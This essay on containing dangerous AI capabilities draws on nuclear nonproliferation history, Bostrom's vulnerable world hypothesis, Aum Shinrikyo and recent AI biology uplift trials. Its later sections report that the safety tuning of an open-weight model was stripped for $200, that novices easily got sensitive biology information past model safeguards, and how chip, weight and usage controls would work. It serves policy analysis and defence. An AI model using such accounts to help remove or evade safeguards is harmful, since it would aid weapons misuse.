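# Institutions for Containing Dangerous AI Capabilities That Are Cheap to Misuse

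## What containing a dangerous capability means

In technology policy, containment means keeping a destructive capability from people who would misuse it. A capability is the power to do something, whether through a person's skill, a machine or a stock of material, and misuse is using that power to cause serious harm. Governments contain capabilities through laws, physical controls, monitoring and international agreements. Nonproliferation is a narrower policy that stops a capability from spreading to new holders but mostly leaves existing holders alone.

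Containment has become pressing because some AI models can attack computer systems or help people make biological weapons. But most of the evidence on what containment can achieve is older and comes from governments' efforts since 1945 to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

Nuclear weapons are much easier to control because the material they require is hard to produce. A bomb needs fissile material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium won't work because only about 0.7 percent of it is the useful isotope, uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share, but it is slow industrial work because the isotopes are chemically alike and differ only slightly in mass. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) classes uranium as highly enriched if it contains at least 20 percent uranium-235. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces,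 so a bomb maker has to irradiate uranium in a reactor and then separate the plutonium from the spent fuel. For planning purposes, the IAEA assumes that someone might make one bomb from 8 kilograms of plutonium, or from highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The equivalent figure for natural uranium is 10 tonnes.

Nine states held about 12,187 nuclear weapons at the start of 2026, according to *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Analysts believe that no non-state group has ever had one. Some have tried. The National Academies' *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* (2024) recounts how the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed in the 1990s to mine uranium, hire Russian nuclear scientists and buy Russian technology. The same committee of American experts concluded, in the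 summary of the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), that states control almost all the weapons, the usable material and the design expertise. Terrorists would therefore need a state's complicity, a failure of its controls, or the failure of the state itself. The committee credits the good record partly to security programs and partly to the difficulty of building a device. It does not say how much each contributed, so it is hard to judge how well similar programs would work in a field without that difficulty.

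### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. His thought experiment starts from a real event. On September 12, 1933, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom then supposes that a chain reaction had needed no rare material, and that Szilard had seen how to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

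Szilard wants to keep this secret, but other physicists will hit on the idea unless they stop publishing the work that leads to it. Few will stop unless he tells them why, and telling them would spread the dangerous knowledge. Meanwhile, physics advances, and a discovery that took genius in 1933 comes within reach of any inventive student.

Szilard goes to Albert Einstein, as he did in reality, and together they persuade President Roosevelt of the danger. Suppose the United States then bans nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories. The government cannot explain the ban without spreading the dangerous knowledge. Universities close their physics departments, and the displaced physicists wonder what the danger could be. Some work it out, and some of these show off by telling a colleague. Someone who thinks the ban foolish publishes the secret in protest. Bostrom points out that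 a secret is hard to keep when many people know it. If 500 people knew, and each had an independent one percent chance of leaking it, the chance that all of them kept quiet would be 0.99^500, or less than one percent. Even if no American talked, scientists abroad would make the discovery themselves.

The remaining option is to take away the materials. Banning metal isn't feasible because civilization depends on it. Governments could ban glassmaking and seize window panes, batteries and magnets, but glass shards would lie about for years and some people would manage to hide their batteries. These measures would probably win political support only after nihilists, extortionists and people who wanted to "see what would happen" had destroyed several cities. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, people live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance, and anyone caught with banned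 materials is executed on the spot. In the pessimistic scenario, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb. The survivors still remember the method, so the danger returns as soon as someone relearns how to make sheet glass.

The thought experiment is openly set up to end badly. It assumes that one short idea is enough to build a bomb, that every house has the ingredients, and that nobody has a defense. Changing any one of these assumptions would make the outcome much less severe. If the bomb also needed a few kilograms of a rare material, the government could guard that material and leave physics departments alone, which is roughly what happened with nuclear weapons. The thought experiment does show how much containment depended on that material being scarce.

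### What Szilard's secrecy achieved

The real Szilard tried to keep the chain reaction secret, and he had more success than his fictional counterpart. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the attempt from the physicists' letters and telegrams in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share sensitive results only among themselves. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic, partly because the reaction he then had in mind would not have worked.

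Szilard tried again to arrange secrecy in early 1939, after chemists in Germany had found that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. The key question was how many new neutrons each split released, since a chain reaction needs more than one. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, responded to the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!", but later agreed to delay a paper. By early April, Szilard and his friends had won over a rival group in Washington, the editor of the main American physics journal and two prominent British physicists. Niels Bohr had doubts but was going along.

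They still needed Frédéric Joliot in Paris, and Joliot refused. He believed in open science and found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact. His team also feared that it would struggle to raise money for work on nuclear power if others published first. An American press release with inaccurate details had also led the team to think the secret was already out. Joliot's team published its estimate of the neutron count on April 22, 1939, and physicists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments.

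The US Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* more or less ends its account of self-censorship there, but Weart follows the story into the next year, when self-censorship worked. In June 1940, with France falling, the physicist Gregory Breit wrote to journal editors proposing that a committee of scientists vet every paper touching on fission. Within a few weeks, the committee had imposed total censorship on American fission research without any government involvement. But on June 15, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step on the route to plutonium, not realizing that their work had anything to do with fission.

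Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for slowing them down inside a reactor. This result did stay secret, and the secrecy may have mattered a great deal. German scientists concluded the opposite from their own experiments and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *New report* (2015), on a case study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more cautious, concluding that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that the project was far behind the American one for other reasons anyway.

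In 1940, secrecy had two advantages that it would not have with the glass-and-battery bomb. The real bomb required a series of discoveries, so withholding a few of them could send a rival down the wrong path. And a rival who knew everything would still have had to produce the fissile material. Even so, secrecy only delayed the bomb's spread. The Soviet Union exploded its own in 1949 with the help of spies, and Bostrom, citing the historian David Holloway, estimates that it would have taken another year or two without them.

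### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom generalizes from the thought experiment by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody knows how to put a ball back. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain capabilities that are extremely likely to cause devastation, unless the world has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade.

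The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for the way the world is run now. It has three features:

1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that nearly everyone condemns.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states, least of all when vital national security interests are at stake.
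3. Motives are diverse. Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Government is incomplete both between states and within them. No higher authority can reliably hold states to an agreement, and even a well-run state does not prevent every murder. A society can survive some murders, but it could not survive the same failure rate if each murderer had a hydrogen bomb.

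Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. It is hard to see how anyone could test it, since it concerns inventions that nobody has made. The paper's classification of the ways a technology could cause disaster is probably more useful, because they call for different remedies.

Easy nukes are the model for what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The easier a technology is to use, the less destructive each use has to be to create such a vulnerability. Suppose that five semi-skilled people could build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons in a year. Terrorism would get much worse, but most cities would probably survive, so this might fall short of a Type-1 vulnerability.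 If the same five people could make a germ that kills billions from a single release, one successful team would be enough. If a lone amateur could destroy a city, no single attacker could ruin civilization, but hundreds of them could, even if they acted separately and didn't know of one another.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have ordinary reasons, rather than fanatical ones, to do it. One example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both the United States and the Soviet Union had forces that could survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, so neither gained much by striking first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each side would have had reason to strike before the other did, even if neither wanted a war.

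The typology has two other types. In Type-2b, a great many people each do a little damage for everyday reasons, as in a much worse version of global warming. In Type-0, well-meaning people use a technology whose hidden risk turns out to be catastrophic.

Keeping a weapon from new holders does little when a first strike is safe for the attacker, because the danger then comes from those who already have the weapon. Containment addresses the Type-1 problem, that of many weak actors, which is the focus from here on. Nuclear history is an imperfect guide to this problem because nuclear controls have mostly worked by restraining states, which are few and easy to locate and usually have a lot to lose. Terrorists have not had the bomb largely because states kept control of the nuclear material.

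### A recipe more than a reactor

The AI capabilities that raise the Type-1 problem are skill at cyberattack and help with biological or chemical weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Aryamehr Fattahi's (2026) summary of an expert assessment backed by over 30 countries, reports that 23 percent of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. The press release for the same assessment, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, mentions underground markets that sell ready-made AI tools to attackers with little skill. A model can carry out much of a cyberattack because the attack happens in software, whereas a person with good advice about a pathogen still needs a laboratory and materials.

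In either case, the developer has to guard a file. A trained AI model consists of its weights, the numbers set by training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and modify it, including by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. An inspector can visit a nuclear reactor, count the fuel that goes in and seal the doors. Weights are harder to control because they can be copied at almost no cost, and a thief leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing to reveal the theft.

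Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and they cannot recall these open-weight models once they are released. Misuse of such models is especially hard to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, another summary of the 2026 assessment. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio estimated that the leading open-weight models lag the leading closed ones by less than a year. If that lag holds and developers keep publishing weights, a dangerous capability that first appears in a closed model will be available in a freely downloadable one about a year later.

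Unlike a recipe, which costs nothing to keep or read, the most capable models need expensive processors to run and vastly more of them to train. This difference matters for containment because processors, unlike numbers, are physical goods that someone has to manufacture and ship.

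## Estimating how tight containment must be

How many attempts a containment regime can afford to miss depends on how many people would attack if they could. A rough estimate multiplies four quantities:

*expected successful attacks = people with the means × share of them who would try × chance that an attempt works × share of attempts that nobody stops*

Suppose all 8 billion people have the means to carry out an attack, one in a million would try, and every attempt succeeds unless someone stops it. If no one intervened, there would be 8,000 attacks. To keep the expected number below one, the authorities would have to stop more than 99.9875 percent of attempts. If only 20 states tried, stopping just over 95 percent would be enough.

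The one-in-a-million figure comes from Bostrom, who finds it plausible that an even larger share of people belong to the undeterrable apocalyptic residual. He gives no data for this, and it is hard to see how anyone could collect any directly.

Even one expected successful attack is a poor result, because it leaves a 63 percent chance of at least one if attacks are independent. Reducing that chance to 10 percent requires stopping about 99.999 percent of the 8,000 attempts, or 99.5 percent of the 20. The risk also accumulates over time, so a regime that misses one attack per decade on average has a 63 percent chance of letting at least one through within ten years.

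Containment can be much less strict if fewer people have the means or if most attempts fail. The table keeps the share who are willing to try at one in a million, except in the last row, where all 20 states try.

| Who has the means | Chance an attempt works | Expected attacks if nobody intervenes | Share to stop to get down to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people | 100% | 8,000 | 99.9875% |
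| 8 billion people | 1% | 80 | 98.75% |
| 8 million people | 100% | 8 | 87.5% |
| 80,000 people | 100% | 0.08 | none |
| 20 states | 100% | 20 | 95% |

With 80,000 capable people, the expected number of attacks is below one even without policing. But when a weapon gets easier to make, both the number of capable people and the chance that each attempt works tend to rise. A tenfold rise in both multiplies the expected number of attacks by a hundred.

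### How many attacks are too many

So far the target has been less than one attack, but a society can survive some kinds of attack many times over. In effect, Bostrom's trade-off between ease and destructiveness changes the number of attacks that containment can allow. In his "very easy nukes" case, anyone can make a portable hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. If civilization could survive the loss of a hundred cities (an invented number), the authorities would still have to stop 98.75 percent of the 8,000 attackers.

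In "moderately easy nukes", the case of the five-person team with one small bomb, most of the world's cities would still be standing even if the police stopped none of the 40 teams. In "moderately easy bio-doom", where the same effort yields a germ that can kill billions, the police would have to stop 39 of the 40 teams to reduce the expected number of successful attacks to one, and 99.75 percent of attempts to reduce it to a tenth. Bostrom thinks that civilization would probably fall within a few years in this case.

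Police don't need to stop such a large share of most crimes, because the prospect of punishment discourages people from trying. Deterrence lowers the second quantity in the formula, the share of people who would try. It should work on most governments and on an extortionist, who wants to survive to spend the money. It fails against someone who expects to die in the attack or doesn't care about prison. Bostrom argues that for a sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would be inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught, because the damage would already be done. The one-in-a-million share must therefore include only people who would try despite deterrence, and they can only be stopped beforehand or denied the means.

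### Why halving the residual helps so little

Another idea is to reduce the number of such people, for example through better mental health care or less extremism. Bostrom claims that halving this group, the apocalyptic residual, would cut the risk from easy weapons by only 5 or 10 percent. Halving the number of attackers would halve the expected number of attacks, but the estimated risk falls much less because we don't know how destructive each attack would be.

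Let R be the number of people in the residual, and N the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization with some new technology. Devastation follows if R is at least N. Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent of humanity is about 1.2 billion deaths, so if each attacker can kill a million people, N is about 1,200. If one attacker can kill everyone, N is 1. Bostrom suggests a roughly log-uniform distribution for N, which treats each order of magnitude as equally likely.

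He also takes for granted that the technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning that the existing residual is large enough to cause devastation. So N lies somewhere in the D orders of magnitude below R. Halving the residual averts devastation only if N falls between R/2 and R. On a logarithmic scale, that interval has a length of log₁₀(2), or about 0.30, out of a total length of D. The risk therefore falls by

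*log₁₀(2) / D ≈ 0.30 / D*

Bostrom's example ranges from a million deaths per attacker to the death of everyone alive. That is about four orders of magnitude, which gives a cut of 7.5 percent. Three orders would give 10 percent and six would give 5 percent, which covers his range. With four orders of magnitude, halving the risk would require shrinking the residual a hundredfold.

If the argument is right, it counts against every modest measure, not only those that reduce the residual. Halving the number of people with the means, or the share of attempts that nobody stops, would reduce the risk as little as halving the residual. Raising the share of attempts stopped from 90 to 95 percent would cut the risk by 7.5 percent, and raising it to 99.9 percent would cut it by half.

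But it applies only when there are already more than enough attackers to cause devastation. Suppose a single attack would be catastrophic and the expected number of attacks is 0.1. The chance of catastrophe is then 9.5 percent, and halving the number of attackers nearly halves it, to 4.9 percent. This second case describes a capability that few people can use, so modest measures help much more before the capability spreads. Bostrom makes a similar exception for the first few years of a new technology, when perhaps only specialists in one kind of laboratory can use it and screening job applicants could make a real difference.

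### What Aum Shinrikyo could and could not do

Biological attacks are so rare that the record is weak evidence of how many people would like to carry one out. The low count could mean that hardly anyone wants to, or that many people do but can't. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* cites an estimate that biological attacks make up about 0.02 percent of all terrorist attacks in history. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* found a single successful terrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen, the anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001. Investigators attributed them to an American bioweapons researcher who had stolen the anthrax from his own laboratory, so he was one of the few people who already had the means.

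Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is a rare example of a group that certainly wanted a nuclear weapon, though it failed to get one. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, according to the nonproliferation scholar Philipp Bleek in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. One of its leaders put its net worth at about $1.5 billion, according to Olson (1999) in *Aum Shinrikyo*. The cult's head, Shoko Asahara, went from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it, apparently after his party's humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary election.

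Much of what researchers know about the weapons programs comes from interviews with former members, some of them on death row, for a study of the same name by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the study, and Bleek took part in its early stages. The cult's scientific leaders included a physician, a chemist with a master's degree and a former graduate student in virology, who ran the biological program.

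That program killed nobody, although the cult made about ten attempts to spread anthrax or botulinum toxin in cities. It produced hundreds of tonnes of supposedly poisonous liquid, but one member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no signs of illness. Bleek thinks it most likely that the cult never obtained a dangerous strain of either organism. Even with one, it would have struggled to grow the bacteria, protect its own people and spread the product, because it was bad at all three. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), from CNAS, which also published the study, reports that Danzig stressed the need for a "hands-on feel" for growing bacteria. The head of the program had worked on viruses and lacked that feel.

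The cult had more success with chemical weapons, because a trained chemist could follow a known recipe with equipment sold on the open market. It released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people, by CNAS's count, and injured thousands. Olson describes a plant designed to make thousands of kilograms of sarin a year, but Danzig and colleagues concluded in their second edition that the cult never got factory production working and made its sarin in the laboratory. Asahara's doctor, whom they interviewed in prison, thought a few more years would have been enough.

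Aum's structure was partly to blame. A small inner circle did most of the work, which kept the programs secret but shut out people with useful skills. Danzig and colleagues expect other groups to face the same dilemma. An AI model that gave competent advice might ease that dilemma, since a plotter could consult it without recruiting anyone. Asahara also gave authority and money to people who were badly placed to make technical judgments. In *Aum Shinrikyo’s Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) similarly blame fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership.

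The case gives some evidence about each quantity in the formula. Bleek counts roughly a dozen members of the inner circle who personally carried out crimes, including the attacks. In a country of about 125 million people, that is about one in ten million, a tenth of the assumed share, though the count covers only one group and only people who actually carried out crimes. Ten independent tries with no successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. But the tries were hardly independent, since the same people kept repeating the same mistakes. Danzig and colleagues see the failures more as a warning than a comfort, because the cult was persistent and its chemical program eventually worked.

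Police pressure hindered the cult more than one would expect for a group labeled undeterrable. Danzig and colleagues call the police pursuit of the cult lax, but even occasional investigations, or the expectation of one, set the weapons work back badly. In 1990, after the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult feared a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, which the police did not know existed. People who don't fear punishment may still fear being interrupted, at least when their plan takes years and needs buildings. The police would have much less to disrupt if someone needed only a laptop and an afternoon.

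### Attacks with many steps

A biological attacker must succeed at every step in a series. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson model this in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) as N independent steps between intent and a biological event. The chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, which is near zero for weak actors, then climbs steeply and levels off near one. Power in the model follows a power law, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare.

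A made-up example shows how the two assumptions interact. Suppose a strong actor, such as a state laboratory, has a 0.9 chance of passing each step, and a weak one has a 0.1 chance. Over six steps, the strong actor succeeds about 53 percent of the time and the weak one about once in a million. Even if there are a thousand times as many weak actors as strong ones, and all are equally willing, a successful attack will almost certainly come from a strong one. With only two steps, a strong actor is just 81 times as likely to succeed as a weak one, so the weak actors as a group carry out about 12 times as many successful attacks as the strong ones.

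Sandberg and Nelson find the same pattern in their model. If a biological event occurs, the likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, but as the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators. Removing steps could therefore shift the containment problem quite suddenly from a few states to many individuals. Keeping even one step very hard helps a great deal, because the chance of completing the whole chain can't exceed the chance of passing its hardest step.

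### Whether the world is becoming more vulnerable

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any such shift is under way. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his response to Bostrom's paper, he notes that many people in technology believe small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or hacking, but he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapon lethality through history and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. The index climbs steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

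Hanson also worries that extreme but unlikely scenarios may be a poor guide to how much governance the world needs, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. One can also imagine extreme scenarios in which governance is itself the disaster, and it is hard to weigh the two sets of scenarios against each other. Bostrom admits that he says almost nothing about the downsides of governance, because he thinks they are already well known. Hanson replies that there may be downsides, as well as upsides, that nobody has yet appreciated.

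Bostrom's hypothesis doesn't need a trend, because it concerns what happens if a sufficiently bad technology arrives. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers Hanson more directly. It argues that bioterrorism has been rare and weak mostly because of technological limits, and that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. On this view, casualty figures would stay flat until those limits eased. Sandberg's two contributions fit together in the same way, because a chain of hard steps keeps the risk from small actors near zero until enough of the steps become easy.

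The reply is fair, but if both sides expect flat figures, those figures can't support the claim that many people are waiting for the means, and Aum is only one group. Hanson is right that nobody has measured the trend. But his data can't give early warning, because they would show a change only after people had died. By October 2026, leading AI developers and government AI institutes were treating a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. That is expert judgment, and Hanson could reasonably ask for more evidence. Experiments can supply some by testing whether AI makes the individual steps easier.

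### Whether AI makes novices more capable

The largest laboratory trial so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller effect than its designers expected. It recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to work through five tasks modeled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

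Three of the tasks formed the core of the work. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. Growing cells was the easiest of the three, and 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded at it, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further before failing, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

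So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers expected completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is decent evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models and weak evidence against a moderate one.

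AI made a much bigger difference to tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices problems from eight sets of tests relevant to biological weapons, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. The usual safeguards were not much of an obstacle, as 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

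The trials suggest that the models of mid-2025 helped a lot with knowing what to do but little with doing it. Aum's biologists got stuck roughly at the doing, though they seem to have had trouble with both. Small gains could still compound over many steps. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of five independent steps, it would raise the chance of completing all five more than fivefold, and a regime that previously needed to stop 99 percent of attempts would need to stop about 99.8 percent. Hong and colleagues saw no such compounding in their core tasks, but with only nine finishers in total, they could hardly have detected it.

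Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Newer models make fewer of the errors that hindered their participants, and people are getting better at using them. But the trial gave participants a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

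## Finding something scarce to control

An attacker needs knowledge, skilled people, materials and equipment to build a weapon, but only the finished product to use one that someone else has built. A government needs to control only one of these if it is a choke point, meaning a scarce and detectable input without which nobody can obtain the capability. Controlling a choke point reduces the number of people with the means to attack, and the authorities don't need to know who those people are.

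Four tests help identify an input to control. The input has to be necessary, because attackers will otherwise switch to a substitute. It has to be scarce, with few sources and no quick way to make more. The authorities have to be able to detect when someone makes, moves or hoards it. And its dangerous use has to be separable from its legitimate ones, or controls will disrupt the legitimate uses more than society will accept. The glass and metal in Bostrom's thought experiment were necessary, but they were abundant and constantly used for harmless purposes.

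### Testing the ingredients of a bomb

Fissile material does well on all four tests. Every nuclear bomb needs it and few plants can make it. It is radioactive, which helps border guards find it and inspectors check its composition. Separating dangerous from legitimate use is a little harder, because the same centrifuges can make both reactor fuel and bomb material. But most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5 percent or less, far below the roughly 90 percent that weapon designers prefer, so a government can allow the fuel and forbid the bomb material.

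Design knowledge is also necessary, but once it leaks it is neither scarce nor detectable, because anyone with a copy can quietly make another. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites historical research showing that access to weapon designs has often not been enough for a country to acquire nuclear weapons. Skilled people are scarcer than designs, but most physicists do harmless work, and a free country can't lock them up or inventory them as it does materials.

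Equipment is a better target than people, though suppliers are fairly numerous. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, controls a list of goods with both civil and nuclear uses. Each has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to figures that Sastry and colleagues cite.

A choke point helps only if everything downstream of it stays secure, since someone who steals a finished bomb doesn't need centrifuges. This is manageable with nuclear weapons because the weapons and the material are physical objects, and a thief gets only what he can carry away.

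### Testing the ingredients of an AI model

Sastry and colleagues apply similar tests to AI. They rate each input on how easily outsiders can detect it, how easily its owner can keep others from using it, how easy it is to measure, and how few suppliers it has. Computing power, or "compute", gets the highest rating on all four. Data, algorithms and talent never rate above medium. The trained model rates high only on having few producers, and it rates low on detection and measurement. These ratings are judgments, but the reasons behind them are fairly concrete.

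In early 2024, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing the graphics processors used in data centers. AI chips meet this test better than most nuclear equipment does. They are also reasonably easy to separate from ordinary computing. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 data-center AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a regulator could control them without restricting phones and laptops.

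Detection is less certain. A big data center needs a building the size of several football fields and dozens of megawatts, so it is easy to spot from satellite images or utility records. But seeing the building doesn't reveal what its chips are computing, and because chips aren't radioactive, a smuggled crate of them is harder to find at a port than a crate of uranium.

Whether chips pass the test of necessity depends on whether the attacker wants to train a model or only to run one. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government before training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sastry and colleagues assume that a leading chip of the time performs 990 trillion operations per second, that developers use 30 percent of that capacity, and that renting the chip costs $5.60 an hour. The time needed is then

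*10²⁶ / (990 × 10¹² × 0.3) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 94 million chip-hours*

which would cost about $520 million. Running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, and at the same price 36 chips would cost about $200 an hour. A terrorist group could afford that, and prices have since changed in the attacker's favor.

| Input | To train a frontier model | To run one copy | Main weakness as a choke point |
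|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Tens of thousands | Perhaps a few dozen, fewer for small models | Anyone with the weights needs few of them |
| Skill and algorithms | Essential | Moderate skill is enough | Ideas spread, and talent is hard to measure |
| Model weights | Training produces them | Essential | Copying is cheap and hard to detect |
| Access through a company's servers | Not needed | Replaces owning chips and weights | The company has to recognize harmful requests |

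Chips still limit how many copies of a model someone can run. Even in 2024, most AI computing went into running models rather than training them, because popular services have millions of users. An attacker would have to rent or hide a lot of hardware to run thousands of copies at once, but could get a few weeks of advice about a pathogen without it.

Some dangerous models also take much less compute to train. The 2023 order set its threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than the general one.

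Algorithms, like bomb designs, are hard to restrict. The US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s and failed. Much of the know-how behind frontier models is still unpublished, but anyone who can download a finished model doesn't need it.

Weights are the most awkward input to control, because they are necessary but can stop being scarce overnight. While the developer keeps them secret, everyone else has to go through its servers, where it can log and refuse requests and ban customers. Once they are public, anyone with moderate expertise in machine learning can skip the expensive training. Removing the safeguards is cheap too. In an experiment that Sastry and colleagues describe, researchers removed them from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, with one processor and $200. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to releasing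 weights. Someone with a published bomb design still needs uranium, but someone with published weights already has what the scarce input was used to produce.

### Three layers of nonproliferation

No single input is a sufficient choke point for AI, so a containment plan has to combine several. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose controls on chips, weights and the use of finished models. They aim these controls at "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states, and expect the threat of mutual sabotage to restrain the superpowers.

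Hendrycks and colleagues propose treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, an approach they call compute security. Sellers would need a license naming the chips and the buyer, and buyers would have to report every resale or move. Inspectors, helped by tamper-evident cameras, would check that chips were at their recorded locations and verify the disposal of old ones. New firmware could add some protection by letting a chip estimate its location, to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, from how long signals take to arrive from several known places. The firmware could also shut the chip down if it was in an unauthorized country or failed to receive a periodic cryptographic permission. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

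Information security protects model weights and the research ideas behind them. Companies would vet employees, limit who can reach the weights and watch for insiders who might leak them. Hendrycks and colleagues want security that can stop well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders, but they consider stopping the best state spies implausible. Trying to do so could take years and would drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They also think theft by a rival superpower may be much less dangerous than public release, which nobody can reverse. They therefore suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist.

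AI security covers the models that people use through a company's servers. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, and they filter inputs and outputs. They can also add "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when its internal activity indicates it is working on a weapons topic. Virologists with a legitimate need could get fuller access after an identity check. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would be presumed partly liable if someone used their model to cause great harm.

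The case for compute security rests partly on a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute used to train a model and its score on standard tests. Hendrycks and colleagues infer that chip controls substantially limit rogue actors. Their inference is convincing for a group that has to train its own model, but a group with someone else's weights needs only enough chips to run them. Most of the protection against terrorists therefore comes from keeping the weights secret. Chip controls probably do more against small hostile states, which might otherwise train their own models.

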